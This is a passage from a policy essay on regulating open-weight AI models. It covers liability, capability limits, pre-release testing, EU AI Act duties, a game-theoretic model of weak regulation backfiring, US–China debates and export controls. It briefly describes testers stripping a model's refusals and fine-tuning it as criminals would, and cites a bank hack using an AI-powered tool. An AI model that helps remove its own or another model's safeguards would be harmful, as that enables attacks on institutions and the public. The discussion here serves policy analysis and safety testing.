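The tax should also reflect benefits to outsiders. If defenders used the same model to prevent $15 million of damage, the developer should receive a subsidy of $12 million. For most releases, nobody knows whether the developer should pay a tax or receive a subsidy.

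### Making developers liable

Liability doesn't require anyone to forecast the damage, because a court measures it after it happens. But the victim needs a defendant they can identify, sue and collect money from.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The banks could sue the attacker if the police identify them, or the makers of the tool, who may have little money. They could also sue DeepSeek, but it could argue that a stranger committed the crime. A Korean court might struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

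Even a large developer can't pay for a catastrophe. If a company worth $20 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, it could pay at most 0.2% of the damage. Requiring developers to carry insurance, as many countries do for nuclear power plants, would help only up to the insured amount.

Liability for negligence is more promising. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described a negligent defendant as one who skips a precaution when B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to test how dangerous its model could become if criminals modified it, and the test would prevent a 1% chance of a $300 million loss. PL is $3 million, which is more than the $1 million cost, so skipping the test would be negligent. Casper and colleagues found that nine of ten organisations with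 popular open models reported no such test. A negligence rule could change that, even if few victims won their cases.

The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service may not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

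The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a US safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain conditions. This would suit open models well if the conditions included realistic tests of tampering. Without such conditions, it would remove one of the few financial reasons a developer has to be careful.

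### A limit that stops at the border

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with fixed limits when a government is unsure how much compliance would cost companies. A limit is safer if harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a tax that is slightly too low can let companies go well past it. This favours limits for epidemics, and for everyday attacks when responders are nearly overwhelmed. Since nobody can measure the total risk well enough to divide it among developers, a practical limit would have to apply to specific abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and building complete attacks on them.

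A limit in one country may achieve very little. Suppose the United States had stopped its developers from releasing leading models in December 2026. Amazon Ergo would have stayed closed, but anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's list. Criminals would have lost almost nothing, and American companies would have had more reason to rely on Chinese models. A national limit helps only while the country's own developers are ahead of those elsewhere in a dangerous ability.

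International agreement has hardly begun. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The American government opposes international regulation. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Neither effort limits releases or provides the sanctions that Ostrom found in successful commons.

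### Testing before release

Requiring tests before a developer publishes weights is the obvious way to make a delay useful. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

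A workable rule would need four parts:

1. The developer notifies the government when a model passes a set level of ability.
2. Independent testers remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it, as a criminal would, before they measure what it can do.
3. The developer waits for a fixed period, during which companies at risk receive warnings or early access.
4. A regulator can postpone publication if the results exceed a limit it announced beforehand.

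The same tests can apply to open and closed models, but the limits should be stricter for open ones, because their developers can't block requests after release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release along these lines, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. The paper points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

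In December 2026, no US federal law required testing of AI models before release. The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July could publish a warning but had no power to delay the release of its weights.

In November 2026, Zhipu published a voluntary framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities come close to those of the best models, so it would not apply to a small translation model. In it, Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Under the framework, a developer assesses its model before training, before release and after release.

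The framework sets stricter triggers for testing open models than for testing closed ones. It leaves out the risk that an AI system escapes human control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes this worse. By its own account, it doesn't settle every conflict between openness and safety. It is still significant because Zhipu, a leading open developer, helped write it and can't easily dismiss the risks as an invention of its closed competitors. But Zhipu released GLM-5.3 three months before the framework, so the real test will be whether Zhipu ever delays a model because of it.

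### What the EU requires

The EU already requires some developers to assess their models. Its AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones, but only up to a certain size. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that developers of closed models must provide to regulators and customers. It still has to summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

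This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is roughly 6 × the number of weights used for each token × the number of training tokens. For example, a model that uses 60 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

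A developer can also lose the exemption by using a restrictive licence. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such licences are probably not free and open in the sense the Act requires.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

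Ordering a developer to withdraw an open model does little once people have downloaded it, and the EU's voluntary code of practice partly reflects this. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the code encourages open developers to focus on clear documentation and pre-release safeguards. The Commission's most useful power over open models is therefore to evaluate them early. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

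On 2 December 2026 the EU also began to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. Open models add considerably to the risk of this misuse. Regulators can apply the ban to apps and websites much more easily than to an image model on someone's own computer. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

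### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety requirement that applies only to the businesses using a model, and not to its developer, can make those businesses' products less safe. Many people would rather regulate the businesses than the developer because the same model may run both a hospital chatbot and a spelling checker, and only the chatbot can endanger a patient.

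They use a game between a "generalist" and a "specialist", like the one Qiu and colleagues later used for openness rules. The generalist builds a model with safety level β₀. The specialist adapts it and raises the level to β₁. In the simplest version, customers pay r for each unit of final safety, the generalist gets a share δ of the revenue, and the payoffs are:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

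The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster and faster as a company does more of it.

Suppose r is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without any rule, each company adds one unit of safety, and the product reaches a safety level of 2. If a government requires specialists to reach at least 1.8, the generalist knows the specialist must meet that level even without help, so it stops working on safety and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the work and stops at 1.8, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule.

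| Rule | Generalist's safety work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a requirement for the specialist alone changes nothing if it is below 1.5, lowers safety if it is between 1.5 and 2, and raises safety if it is somewhat stricter, but the strict rule leaves the specialist with no profit. If both companies face requirements, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without any rule. Both gain because each company normally ignores the half of the extra revenue that goes to the other, and the rule commits both to doing more.

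Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect whenever the generalist would do some safety work without a rule and the specialist would make a profit. They assume that the specialist's work can fully replace the generalist's and that the government strictly enforces the rule. The effect also depends on how the companies share revenue. If the generalist in this example received less than a fifth, it would gain more by continuing its safety work, and the rule for the specialist would leave safety at 2.

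Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect because the provider's fee depends on how much each firm gains from the provider's safety work, including the work the firm no longer has to do itself. A legal minimum doesn't remove that saving, so the provider still gets paid for its safety work. In the earlier example with ten firms and a safety level of 8, a legal minimum of 9 would make each firm collect one more unit of data and leave the provider's 5.25 units unchanged. A minimum of 7 would have no effect.

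An open developer charges no such fee. If it sells chips or hosting to everyone who builds on its model, it resembles the generalist in Laufer and colleagues' game, because it earns money from popular applications no matter who made them safe. This is a good reason to regulate the developers of open models as well as the businesses that use them. An even simpler reason is that criminals who deliberately misuse a model won't comply with a rule about applications.

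### The American debate about Chinese models

The debate about open weights in Washington is largely about China. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. It concentrates on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, as Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

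The committees' chairmen compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to replace, because developers can rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from.

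The comparison works well for hidden origins but less well for dependence. A supplier can stop servicing its equipment, but China can't take back weights that an American company has already downloaded. It can, however, stop releasing better ones, which would hurt companies that had planned on using them.

Concerns about Chinese models are mostly about harm to American users, such as harm from flaws that ordinary tests miss. Disclosure fits that problem fairly well, since customers who know which model a product uses can decide whether to accept it. The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

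A ban on using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. Amodei opposes one because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." It would stop law-abiding American start-ups from using the models, but not ransomware gangs abroad. A ban would also protect American developers, including Anthropic, from competition, as Amodei admits.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor blacklisted more of their developers over distillation. Zhou describes limits on government purchasing, technical defences and support for American competitors. As an example of a technical defence, Anthropic has made it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning and train other models on it. If this works, open models could fall further behind closed ones, which would help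 defenders whatever the measure's commercial purpose.

### Control after release

The effect of export controls depends heavily on timing. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to the Chinese trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

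The order took effect quickly because Anthropic still controlled the models. Giving Moonshot the same order after it published Kimi K3 would have achieved nothing. American export rules also generally exclude published information. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, the places people must pass through to get or use a model. Three chokepoints remain after release.

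Hosting sites can slow the spread of altered models by removing them. If removing ready-made copies cut the number of newly capable attackers in the ransomware example from 2,000 to 500, the expected harm would fall from $3 million to $750,000 a year. Removal works against casual offenders but not against a determined gang.

Cloud companies are best placed to check who uses models too large to run at home. They could refuse customers who can't explain why they need so many chips, though this would place some burden on honest customers and reduce their privacy somewhat.

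Chip controls can delay the next leading model, because training one takes many thousands of chips. They do much less to stop criminals from using a model that has already been released, because running it takes far fewer chips. The controls work best when several chip-making countries apply them together.

### China's position

China, unlike the United States, can stop most of the leading open models before their developers publish them. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and interfaces. Transferring the technology itself would fall under the controls, with a simpler licence for open-source exports, AsiaOne reports. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine,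 photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while public consultation ran until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later, so the proposal evidently didn't prevent the release of the year's strongest open model. There was no sign of final rules by early December.

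China's commerce ministry gave misuse, such as using AI to write malicious code that attacks infrastructure, as one reason for the proposed controls. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability." Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors the internet closely. Webster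 wrote this in mid-August, before Anthropic's tests showed that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview.

China's choice involves an externality between countries. China gets much of the commercial benefit from its open models, while many of the victims of misuse live elsewhere, so its government has reason to allow more releases than would be best for the world. But attackers can also use these models against Chinese hospitals and banks, which gives the government a reason to require tests.

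### Public money

Public money is the least controversial remedy, and it can pay for open models as well as for research that makes them safer. Some of the larger commitments are:

- The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million in 2025 to build fully open models for science. The foundation's share was $75 million.
- OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, has a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme.
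- Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly £66 million a year. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, began in 2025 with £15 million.

These sums are small beside China's $8 billion AI fund, although that money goes to many companies. American politicians want to respond. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to support cheap American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

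The economic case for subsidies is weakest for the good models that companies already release to help sell chips or cloud services. It is stronger for fully open models, which researchers need and few companies supply, and strongest for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A government could offer a prize for such a safeguard and pay only if independent teams failed to break it. It could also pay people to repair the flaws that AI finds in free software, since maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

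Governments should attach conditions to subsidies for the most capable open models. Public money that speeds up a dangerous release worsens the externality, so recipients should have to test the model for misuse, using the methods a criminal would, before publishing it.

### The case against restriction

The strongest objection to restricting open weights is that it would give a few companies and governments control over a technology everyone needs, while barely hindering serious attackers. Intelligence agencies have their own models, and skilled gangs can deceive closed services or download a foreign model. Hospitals, researchers and small companies would face higher prices and could lose access overnight, as customers of Fable 5 did in June. Tse and colleagues list spreading power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights.

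This is a convincing objection to a general ban, or to a national limit on abilities that foreign open models already have. It is less convincing against a delay for the few models that would give the public a new dangerous ability. Older open models would stay available and keep competing with closed ones. The delay wouldn't stop an intelligence agency, but it could stop the much larger group of criminals who can use a capable model but can't build one. Defenders would also get time to repair their systems before those criminals could download the new model.

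Power could still become more concentrated if the rule came to cover more models. A regulator might gradually lower the threshold, and large developers might encourage this because they can afford the tests. A $2 million test is a minor expense for a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but it would end a university project with a budget of $5 million. A legislature could reduce this danger by listing the dangerous abilities in the law, making the rule expire on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it, and paying for non-profit developers' tests.
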